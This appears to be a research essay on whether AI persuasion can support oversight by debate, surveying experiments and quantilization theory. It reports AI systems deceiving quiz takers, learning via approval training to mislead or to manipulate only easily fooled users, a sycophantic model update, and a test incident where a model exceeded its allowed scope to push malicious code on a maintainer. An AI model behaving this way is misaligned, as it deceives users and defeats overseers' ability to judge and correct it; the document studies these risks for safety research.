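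Tadepalli finds little sign that AI models have affected politics, either in the US midterms or through foreign influence campaigns, though models that can beat champion debaters might be expected to have visible effects. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many of the campaigns used ChatGPT to write replies.

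Simon thinks the difficult part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is fairly small given how much better language models are than professionals at persuading people in conversation.

The 1.7% reply rate to one campaign's chatbot texts supports Simon. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports an even lower rate, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI. Even when people do reply, the chatbots record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

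The laboratory results are compatible with the lack of a visible effect in elections. If 1.7% of voters who get a text reply, and the conversation moves each of them by 13 points, the average shift among everyone texted is about 0.2 points, which is too small for any opinion poll to detect.

Laboratory studies may understate how persuasive AI models can be, because researchers who follow normal ethical rules can't directly study tactics such as lying about who is speaking. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated the model's arguments, which placed at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the other, researchers in Zurich secretly let AI accounts argue on the forum, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile. Those accounts lied freely about who they were, with one posing as a trauma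 counsellor. The tests measured different things, so lying may not explain the whole gap. The people on the forum had also chosen to read the arguments, which voters mostly don't.

### A judge has to read the argument

A judge can't ignore the system's messages the way voters can, so the figure to worry about is closer to 13 points than to 0.2.

Judges have some advantages over the people in these experiments, since they have a reason to care about the right answer and developers can choose people who know the subject. But knowledge seems to have helped only a little in the comparison with experts. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

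Judges may also be less critical when they know they are dealing with an AI system. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw an AI's position as fixed and so saw little point in arguing with it.

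It is unclear how far this applies to oversight, because a judge isn't trying to change the system's mind and decides questions with higher stakes than the best time to exercise. An easy precaution would be to have judges write down their strongest objection before giving a verdict.

In these experiments, each person heard a single persuader argue for one side, as in a consultancy. No opponent was there to raise objections the person hadn't thought of or to point out which of the 37 claims were wrong. In a debate, an equally capable opponent could do both, but it would probably make many claims of its own, and the judge might then have more than 70 to weigh.

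## Whether the added persuasion comes from reasons or from manipulation

A model that moves people's opinions by 13 points might be well inside the capability band or already past its upper limit. To find out which, researchers can have the same model argue for the right answer in some conversations and for a wrong one in others. If the model persuades people with good reasons, it should have more influence when it argues for the right answer.

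### Honest and deceptive persuaders in the same quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran a test like this with 1,242 people. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for right answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either one of the other 354 people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The study randomly assigned the persuader an answer to argue for on each question, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers weren't allowed to search the web. They knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

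A follow-up tested another 2024 model, DeepSeek v3, on a partly different set of questions. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the right answer.

| Persuader | Quiz takers alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

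Claude had more influence than the paid persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. People working alone were right 70% of the time. Claude raised that figure by about 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones, which still left quiz takers right more than half the time. On the log-odds scale, which adjusts for having less room to improve near 100%, the two effects are almost equal, at 0.69 up and 0.65 down. DeepSeek had more influence when it argued for wrong answers (0.80) than for right ones (0.51).

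True answers therefore seem to have had an advantage mostly because of what quiz takers already knew. This is a serious problem for oversight by argument, because people need it most on questions they can't answer alone. If Claude's influence stayed equally strong in both directions, it could persuade a judge who started at 50% to accept a false answer as easily as a true one, and would be at the upper limit of the band. This extrapolation is rough because the figures average over very different questions.

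An adviser who is honest only half the time also gives the judge little reason to listen. Averaged over arguments for right and wrong answers, quiz takers scored about 69% with Claude, compared with 70% alone, and about 71% with DeepSeek, compared with 75% alone. Adding an opponent could raise these scores, but only if the rebuttals help the judge identify the right answer. If two copies of Claude argued for opposite answers and their influence cancelled out, the judge would score 70%, the same as alone.

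Quiz takers became more suspicious with experience. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point per question, mostly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they went along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Catching a human persuader had no such effect. This kind of learning only protects people who can spot some of the lies.

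Liu and colleagues also looked for features of the messages that might explain Claude's lead. Claude more often used words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and quiz takers were more likely to go along with persuaders who used them. In the statistical model with the most factors, these words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. The analysis counted words without considering context, and the words may only accompany something else that persuades people. If the words themselves were persuasive, part of the lead came from sounding certain, which gave quiz takers no reason to believe the answer.

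### Facts and false beliefs in conversations about conspiracy theories

People tend to hold conspiracy theories much more firmly than guesses in a quiz, so conversations about these theories are a tougher test of whether evidence can change minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against their particular claims. Their belief fell by about 20%, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect persisted two months later, and believers also became less convinced of conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

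In 2026 the journal *Science* added an expression of concern to the study. Such a notice warns readers about possible problems without retracting the paper. According to Phelan, who wrote a summary for the journal's publisher, the researchers learned that others had trouble reproducing some of the reported values. The researchers then found that the paper and the published analysis had used different criteria for screening participants, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset.

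Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026) reports that the researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis and say their most important conclusion still stands. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The central finding therefore looks sound, although some exact figures may change.

Several follow-up studies suggest that the persuasion came mostly from facts. In the working paper *Just the facts*, the same group varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations no longer persuaded people when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations tailored to people's values reduced their confidence in those claims, but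 no more than conversations tailored to the information behind the claims. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can also counter emerging theories, when people have had little time to become attached to them.

All of these conversations pushed people towards the truth, so they can't show whether the same methods would work for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the researchers allowed the models to lie, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth.

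This fits the quiz results. People who are unsure about a theory have little knowledge to steer them toward the truth, and little else favors it. It also shows how factual claims can persuade people without giving the truth an advantage, because someone who can't check a claim will respond to an invented fact much as they would to a real one.

When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, the case for the conspiracy theories became far weaker. This is encouraging because it suggests that arguments for false conclusions depend on false claims, which an opponent or a fact-checker could find. The instruction may make less difference on policy questions, where both sides can usually find true claims to make. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive on such questions. Models may also stop following an instruction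 to be accurate after being trained on judges' verdicts.

The truth had other advantages. Arguments against the theories caused large changes of belief more often, and these matter most when a judge has to pick a side. Later corrections undid the effect of the misleading conversations. Conversations that argued against the theories also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while misleading ones had little effect on them.

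But participants who talked to the misleading model rated it as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the misleading model.

### How approval training can teach a model to mislead

Training on people's approval repeats three steps: a model writes several answers to a question, a person rates them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the best-rated ones. None of these steps requires the model to have goals or information about the person's beliefs.

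Suppose a model gets half of its answers right and can write in two styles. The plain style shows where the answer is uncertain, and the polished style always includes something that looks like proof. A rater approves every right answer, but also 40% of the wrong answers in the plain style and 70% of the wrong answers in the polished style. Plain answers get approval 70% of the time and polished ones 85%, so training favors the polished style. Switching from plain to polished raises approval by 15 points, although the model is still wrong half the time. If the model had kept the plain style and learned to answer 55% of questions correctly, approval would have risen by only 3 points.

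Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for this kind of training. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. People became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer on QuALITY, the reading test, and about 18 points more likely on programming problems. On the reading test, the models picked up habits such as inventing or cherry-picking evidence.

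This result now looks weaker. Micah Carroll and two colleagues examined the code in 2025 and concluded that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The example with two styles still shows how approval training could teach a model to mislead, but how much this happens in practice is less certain than people often assume.

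In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users and found more extreme behaviour. The models learned, for example, to say that a booking had gone through when it hadn't. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else.

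This failure is worrying for oversight because an average over many judges would hardly show it. A system that learned which judges were careless could manipulate only them and still pass most tests. The researchers also tried adding safety examples to the training and having another model filter out manipulative conversations, which helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. However, the users were simulated, and real people may punish such behaviour more reliably.

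A milder version did reach real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model far too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because the flattery was obvious to users, but a behavior that pleased them without their noticing might have remained.

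### Persuasion without lies

Even a system that never lies can have a lot of influence by choosing what to reveal. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow give an example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

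A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate but has to report the result honestly. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 of them and three in seven of the innocent defendants, which is another 30 people. The judge knows this, so the judge knows that an incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and convicts all 60. Thirty of those convictions are wrong, but the judge correctly acquits the other 40 defendants, so 70% of the verdicts are right.

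The prosecutor has raised convictions from zero to 60 without making the judge more accurate. The judge reasons perfectly and knows the prosecutor's strategy, so most definitions wouldn't count this as manipulation, but it is useless as oversight. An investigation that incriminated only the guilty would have made every verdict correct, so an opponent who could order one would solve the problem.

Language models can apparently learn to persuade in a setting based on this theory. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model to shift another model's opinion on controversial claims. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and the skill carried over to other kinds of listener. The listeners were all models, although 45 people checked samples of one listener's reactions and found them mostly reasonable.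 The reward depended only on the listener's final opinion, so it did not favour selective truth over outright lies.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Another way to separate reasons from manipulation is to look for manipulative tactics in what a model writes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants formed a view about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked to a model that had the hidden goal of pushing them towards one option, while others read one-sided cards without any AI.

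The researchers either told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, or gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Another model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and maligning other groups of people. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies written under the manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of the others.

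More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them. In the supplement task, only the manipulative version reversed people's views more often than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning others was associated with more.

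These links are hard to interpret because a model may appeal to fear or guilt when someone is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons they made. The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned each person to a version at random. It suggests that crude manipulation often added little to the effect of a one-sided case.

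This moderately strengthens the case that the band exists, because if emotional pressure rarely helps a debater win, training on verdicts is less likely to select for it. But the eight tactics don't include cherry-picking, which both versions of the model had to do, or the tone of total certainty that seemed to help Claude. The researchers also didn't know whether the answers the model argued for were true. The experiment therefore can't show whether people had good reasons to change their minds.

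The model had the most influence on investments and the least on supplements, and people in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test with one group of people and one subject may therefore be weak evidence about others.

### Manipulation outside these experiments

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together two years of the institute's research, covering dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, including the comparison with expert persuaders. It also describes an incident during the institute's testing in the summer of 2026, when a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

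The incident differs from the experiments because the model's task was to solve a technical problem, and persuading someone was a way to do that. The incident also had little to do with winning an argument. A software project's maintainer has to decide whether a contribution is safe, which is much like a judge's job in oversight.

Gausen's (2025) talk about the institute's work, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, covers two other kinds of influence. AI systems were better than people at deception. In studies that followed people over time, some came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Models that moderately encouraged a relationship created stronger attachment than those that strongly encouraged one. Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may select for features like these. A system could become harder to leave without giving people anything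 they would value on reflection.

Delusions among chatbot users are the most alarming possible example. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be over half a million of the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate doesn't show how many became ill because of a chatbot, since people who already have these conditions also use chatbots, and some may use them more when unwell.

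Still, a sycophantic model could plausibly make a delusion worse. If a person proposes an unusual idea and the model calls it insightful, the person may return with a bolder version. The model doesn't need to be especially persuasive, because it only has to agree with ideas the person supplies. This is close to Dai's worry about a judge who gradually adopts a strange world view, except that the sycophantic model isn't planning to change the person's views.

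### Whether the upper limit can be a single level

Manipulation appears before AI systems become superhuman persuaders. DeepSeek v3 was about as persuasive as the paid quiz persuaders overall, but it was better at leading people to wrong answers, succeeding 34.7% of the time compared with 28.2%. (This comparison uses only the question types included in both studies, and each study had its own quiz takers.) The flattering version of GPT-4o needed no unusual skill to manipulate people. It is therefore very hard to defend a version of the hypothesis in which systems argue honestly until they reach some high level of ability and only then start to manipulate.

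But the capability band doesn't depend on that version. A system can be below the upper limit and still flatter people or exaggerate, as long as being right helps it persuade them. In the quiz, people who talked to Claude accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, so Claude was below the limit on those questions. A modest form of Kosoy's argument also holds, since nothing in these experiments completely stopped people from reasoning.

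A single upper limit for each system is much harder to defend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be below the limit when the judge knows something about the subject, and close to it when the judge would otherwise have to guess. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, the same models had little trouble promoting falsehoods when they could lie, but much more trouble when they had to be accurate. Current systems may already exceed the limit when a single adviser is free to lie to someone who can't check its claims.

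Researchers could test this by sorting quiz questions by how often people answer them correctly on their own. If honest persuaders still had more influence than deceptive ones on questions where people do no better than chance, good reasons would be adding something beyond what people already knew. Liu and colleagues should already have the data to try this for two models, though the answer would be imprecise with only 18 questions of each type.

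## Quantilization and other limits on optimization

The models that misled quiz takers were never trained on those people's answers. Training on judges' verdicts would add selection pressure, and limiting that pressure might keep a system in the band where its persuasion is useful but not manipulative. Kosoy's proposals depend on such a limit, and ordinary language models are commonly trained with a looser version of it.

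### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An ordinary optimizer looks for the output with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the messages that human experts would write, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this as a compromise between a human and an optimizer. With *q* = 1, the system imitates the experts. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes an optimizer that can only use messages an expert might have written.

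The safety guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Suppose the experts write message *a* with probability *D*(*a*). The quantilizer discards the messages with lower scores and divides the probability of each remaining one by *q*, so that the total is 1 again. The new probability *Q*(*a*) is therefore at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, and no message becomes more than 1/*q* times likelier. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that a message does, and harm is never negative, then

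Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what the experts would have caused. The derivation doesn't depend on the score, so this bound holds even if the score favours manipulation.

Taylor also proved that no method does better than quantilization when developers know only that the base distribution does little harm on average. All of that harm could come from whichever message their system has made much likelier, so a system that makes one message 1,000 times likelier might do 1,000 times the harm. For any given limit on that multiple, a quantilizer achieves the highest average score.

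The guarantee covers harms that become more common but not benefits that disappear. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the value that the score leaves out. Suppose the experts' messages look harmless on average because a few unwelcome warnings prevent disasters and make up for some terrible advice. A quantilizer that ranks messages by the judge's approval might drop the warnings and keep the terrible advice. If the value left out of the score has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

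Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than ordinary optimizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation on only one. The experiments were small and the quantilizers only approximate, but the results suggest that making a quantilizer safer than an optimizer is easier than making it more useful than the people in its base distribution.

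### The gap between useful and manipulative messages

Suppose that one in 50 expert messages would help a judge and one in a million would manipulate the judge. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.02 picks at random from the highest-scoring 2% of these messages. If the score puts the helpful messages at the top, nearly everything the system sends is helpful, and the chance that a message is manipulative is at most 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the original rate.

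Suppose the question is harder, and only the best one in 100,000 expert messages would help. The developers would have to lower *q* to 0.00001, which raises the bound on manipulation to 1 in 10.

These bounds aren't especially cautious, because a message that manipulates the judge probably gets a very high score. The quantilizer is therefore likely to keep all such messages, in which case the actual rate of manipulation equals the bound.

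The same reasoning gives the width of the band. Let *u* be the fraction of base messages that are useful, *m* the fraction that manipulate, and *r* the risk per message that developers will accept. If *q* is much larger than *u*, most of the system's messages are useless. If *q* is smaller than *m*/*r*, the risk is too high. A safe and useful setting exists only if *u* is larger than *m*/*r*, so useful messages must be more than 1/*r* times as common as manipulative ones.

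With an acceptable risk of 1 in 1,000, the developers in the easy example can choose any *q* between 0.001 and 0.02. In the hard example no *q* works, because it would have to be at least 0.001 and at most 0.00001. The ratio *u*/*m* is therefore the width of the band, measured in selection pressure instead of capability. In effect, Kosoy assumes that this ratio is very large.

The ratio probably shrinks on harder questions, where people most need help. A trick that works on a judge may work on any subject, so *m* could stay about the same as questions get harder, while *u* falls. The number of messages also matters, because a system that sends a million messages, each with a 1 in 20,000 risk of manipulating someone, will manipulate someone about 50 times.

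### Quantilizing a conversation

If a single message does the harm, the risks of each message add up, so three messages carry a risk of at most 3 in 20,000. But a conversation can manipulate a judge even when no single message would, as in Dai's example of a judge who gradually adopts a strange world view.

Suppose a manipulative sequence of three messages occurs in one expert conversation in a million, and the system quantilizes each message separately with *q* = 0.02. This can make each message up to 50 times as likely, and the whole sequence up to 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 times as likely. The upper bound on its probability is then 12.5%. For an equally rare sequence of four messages, the bound would exceed 100% and so rule nothing out.

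Developers could avoid this by quantilizing whole conversations, which would bring the bound back to 1 in 20,000. The system would have to sample complete conversations in advance, including the judge's replies. That would require a good model of the judge, which is also what a manipulator needs most.

They could also select less strictly at each step. Keeping the total multiple at 50 requires a *q* of about 0.27 per message over three messages, or about 0.68 over ten. At 0.68, the system can do little more than avoid the worst third of what an expert might say next.

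Kosoy extends the method to longer sequences in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*. She assumes an unknown penalty at each step, rather than allowing any kind of harm, and shows that a reasonably fast algorithm can then find the best strategy. This assumption fits a debate in which each false statement causes separate harm. It could cover gradual persuasion only if the description of each step included everything said so far, and the number of possible conversations would then be enormous.

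Starting a new conversation doesn't necessarily reset the risk. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a system that quantilizes each day of stock trading separately, where correlations between the days can compound into something much worse. A judge who hears from the same system every day is in a similar position, because beliefs formed on Monday affect which arguments will work on Tuesday.

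### Whether any base distribution is safe

One in a million may be a reasonable guess for messages that stop a judge from reasoning, but it is far too low for flattery and one-sided facts. If one expert message in 200 uses such a tactic, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.02 could send such messages up to a quarter of the time, and if one in 50 does, it could send them every time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also warns that developers get a setting that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Lowering *q* is tempting because the first increases in risk seem unimportant. Each halving doubles the possible rate of manipulation, which might mean a rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 early on, but later means a rise from 1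 in 4 to 1 in 2.

One natural source is a language model trained on human writing and prompted to write as a good and capable person would. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, points out that the model might imitate someone who merely believes they are good. As *q* falls, the system picks outputs less typical of people. Some of these could come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a human expert. A commenter on the essay thought unsafe material in the training data would be a bigger problem than the selection itself.

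Models trained on people's approval are an even worse choice of base distribution. The guarantee is only relative to that distribution, so if the base model has learned to invent evidence, the quantilizer may do so up to 1/*q* times as often.

A discussion of *When to use quantilization* uses schoolteachers to illustrate the problem. A school picks a teacher at random from those whose pupils got high test scores. This works reasonably well if only a few teachers got those scores by drilling their pupils for the test, but it gives no protection if all the teachers exploited the test as far as they could. Lawyers and politicians could be a similarly bad source of arguments, because they already compete to win people over.

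Developers could try to build a cleaner source by paying experts to write plainly and having other people reject anything manipulative. With *q* = 0.02 and an acceptable risk of 1 in 1,000, the source must contain at most one manipulative message in 50,000. To be 95% confident of this, checkers would have to read about 150,000 messages without finding a manipulative one, and they would have to be people who wouldn't be fooled by one.

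A trustworthy source might also not be useful enough. Picking from the best one in 1,000 messages requires about 1,000 drafts but provides only as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices. According to the essay on generative models, a quantilizer that is nearly as safe as a person won't be much more capable than one. A quantilizer that performs like a lucky expert can still teach a layperson something, so it would be useful in part of the capability band, but scalable oversight is meant for systems that know more than any expert.

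Separating knowledge from argument might help. Developers could train a system as hard as they like on problems whose answers a computer can check, and limit only how it selects messages for a judge. This works only if the training on those problems doesn't teach the system to manipulate people, and the model that tried to persuade a software maintainer during a cybersecurity test is a reason for doubt.

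### Picking the best of several drafts

A participant in a discussion published by Forethought, who was proposing a different way to make AI systems cautious, called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Quantilizing without training is easier, because a language model can write many drafts and a program can pick one at random from the top few percent. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests that taking the best of *n* drafts is simpler and almost as good.

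Best-of-*n* sampling has the same kind of guarantee. A message can win only if it appears among the *n* drafts, so its chance of being chosen is at most *n* times its ordinary probability. The best of 50 drafts therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.02. Under that limit, the quantilizer's messages rank slightly higher on average, at the 99th percentile of ordinary drafts compared with about the 98th for the best of 50.

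Common kinds of influence can still grow under a strict limit on the multiple. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the open models became noticeably more persuasive when a reward model chose each reply from as few as 12 drafts.

### The point at which more selection does harm

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as selection gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers, then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and scored those answers with the large model. As selection got stronger, the true score at first rose along with the smaller model's score, then fell while the smaller model's score kept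 rising.

They measured the amount of selection by KL divergence. To calculate it, take an output of the new system, work out how many times likelier it is than before, take the logarithm, and average this over everything the new system produces. For best-of-*n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to about 2.9 for 50 drafts and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues found simple curves for the true score *R* in terms of *d*, the square root of the divergence:

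- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α measures how much selection helps at the start, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. Both differ between reward models and between the two methods.

The true score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

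With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 drafts. The benefit disappears at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million drafts. Best-of-*n* therefore reaches harmful divergences slowly. Reinforcement learning can reach them much faster, since its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed more divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so an amount that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

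The curves are useful for prediction. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using at most 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more selection could be applied before results got worse. This supports the expectation that better judges raise the upper limit.

A larger persuader, however, didn't peak earlier. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and it didn't exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one did. This is some evidence that selection pressure matters more than capability, although it comes from only two models, both small by current standards.

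Gao and colleagues warn that none of their models could actively manipulate the reward model, and that the curves may stop holding once models can. A similar failure would occur at the upper limit of the band if systems learned to manipulate late. A developer who extrapolated the smooth curve would then overestimate how much selection was safe.

The experiment also leaves out mistakes in the labels, the error that matters most for oversight. Its labels came from the large reward model, so they were correct by definition, whereas in oversight by argument they come from a judge who can be wrong. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh labels during training would delay the decline, but fresh verdicts from a judge whom the system has already misled would only repeat the judge's mistakes.

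Some newer methods train a system directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods well too.

### How much pressure a given number of verdicts can support

More verdicts make a reward model more accurate, but they raise the safe amount of selection very slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the improvement that a system can achieve grows with

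√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL divergence.

Both parts of the formula come from the fact that the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average. Even perfect selection therefore has quickly diminishing returns. A limit on divergence restricts how many answers a system can effectively choose among. The data impose a similar restriction, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about any others. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further selection mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

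Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log *M*. This doubles the safe limit on divergence but raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the people and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the best true score, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

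However, averaging over many verdicts removes random noise but not the effect of a trick that fools the judge every time. The formula is therefore best treated as an optimistic limit for judges who are careless but not exploitable. The researchers haven't yet tested it on human preferences.

### Penalties on divergence

During reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. In theory, the model maximizes the penalized reward by multiplying the reference probability of each output by e^(score/λ) and then rescaling, where λ is the strength of the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives this formula and notes that best-of-*n* comes close to the same result when scores have a maximum.

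But KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so it limits rare outputs much less strictly than a quantilizer does. A system that sends the best of 50 drafts has a divergence of about 2.9 and sends a one-in-a-million message at most once in 20,000 times. Another system could have the same divergence and send that message a quarter of the time. The message would be 250,000 times more likely, but the logarithm of 250,000 is only about 12, and since the message is sent a quarter of the time, it adds only about 3 to the average.

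The penalty can also miss small changes that have large effects. Training usually adds it up token by token (roughly, word by word). *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if the reward depends only on a model's final answer, the way to raise it with the smallest penalty is to change the answer and leave the reasoning before it mostly alone. A persuader could similarly keep an expert's argument and change only the few words that affect the verdict.

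In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the true score at any given distance.

### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case in which a KL penalty fails completely. If an output's score is its true quality plus an error, whether the penalty fails this way depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

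Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*². The reference model makes an error above 1,000 once in a million outputs. A system that makes one once in 1,000 outputs raises its average score by at least one point, with a divergence from the reference model of only about 0.006. Errors above a million would give the same gain with less divergence. The reference model makes these once in a trillion outputs, and the system would need to make them once in a million, for a divergence of about 0.00001. By going further into the tail, the system can reach any average score with almost no divergence. The true quality hardly changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before.

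This doesn't work if large errors are rare enough. If the chance of an error above *t* is e^(−*t*), producing an error of 1,000 once in every 1,000 messages requires a divergence of about 1, and larger errors require no less.

"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimization achieves no more than the reference model could. The consequences for oversight could still be serious, because a system that manipulates one judge in 1,000 would look almost exactly like the reference model.

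Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, which is essentially a quantilizer. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true quality isn't, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality back down to that of an ordinary output. Taylor's guarantee still holds, since it limits harm, but a very small *q* would then add risk without any benefit.

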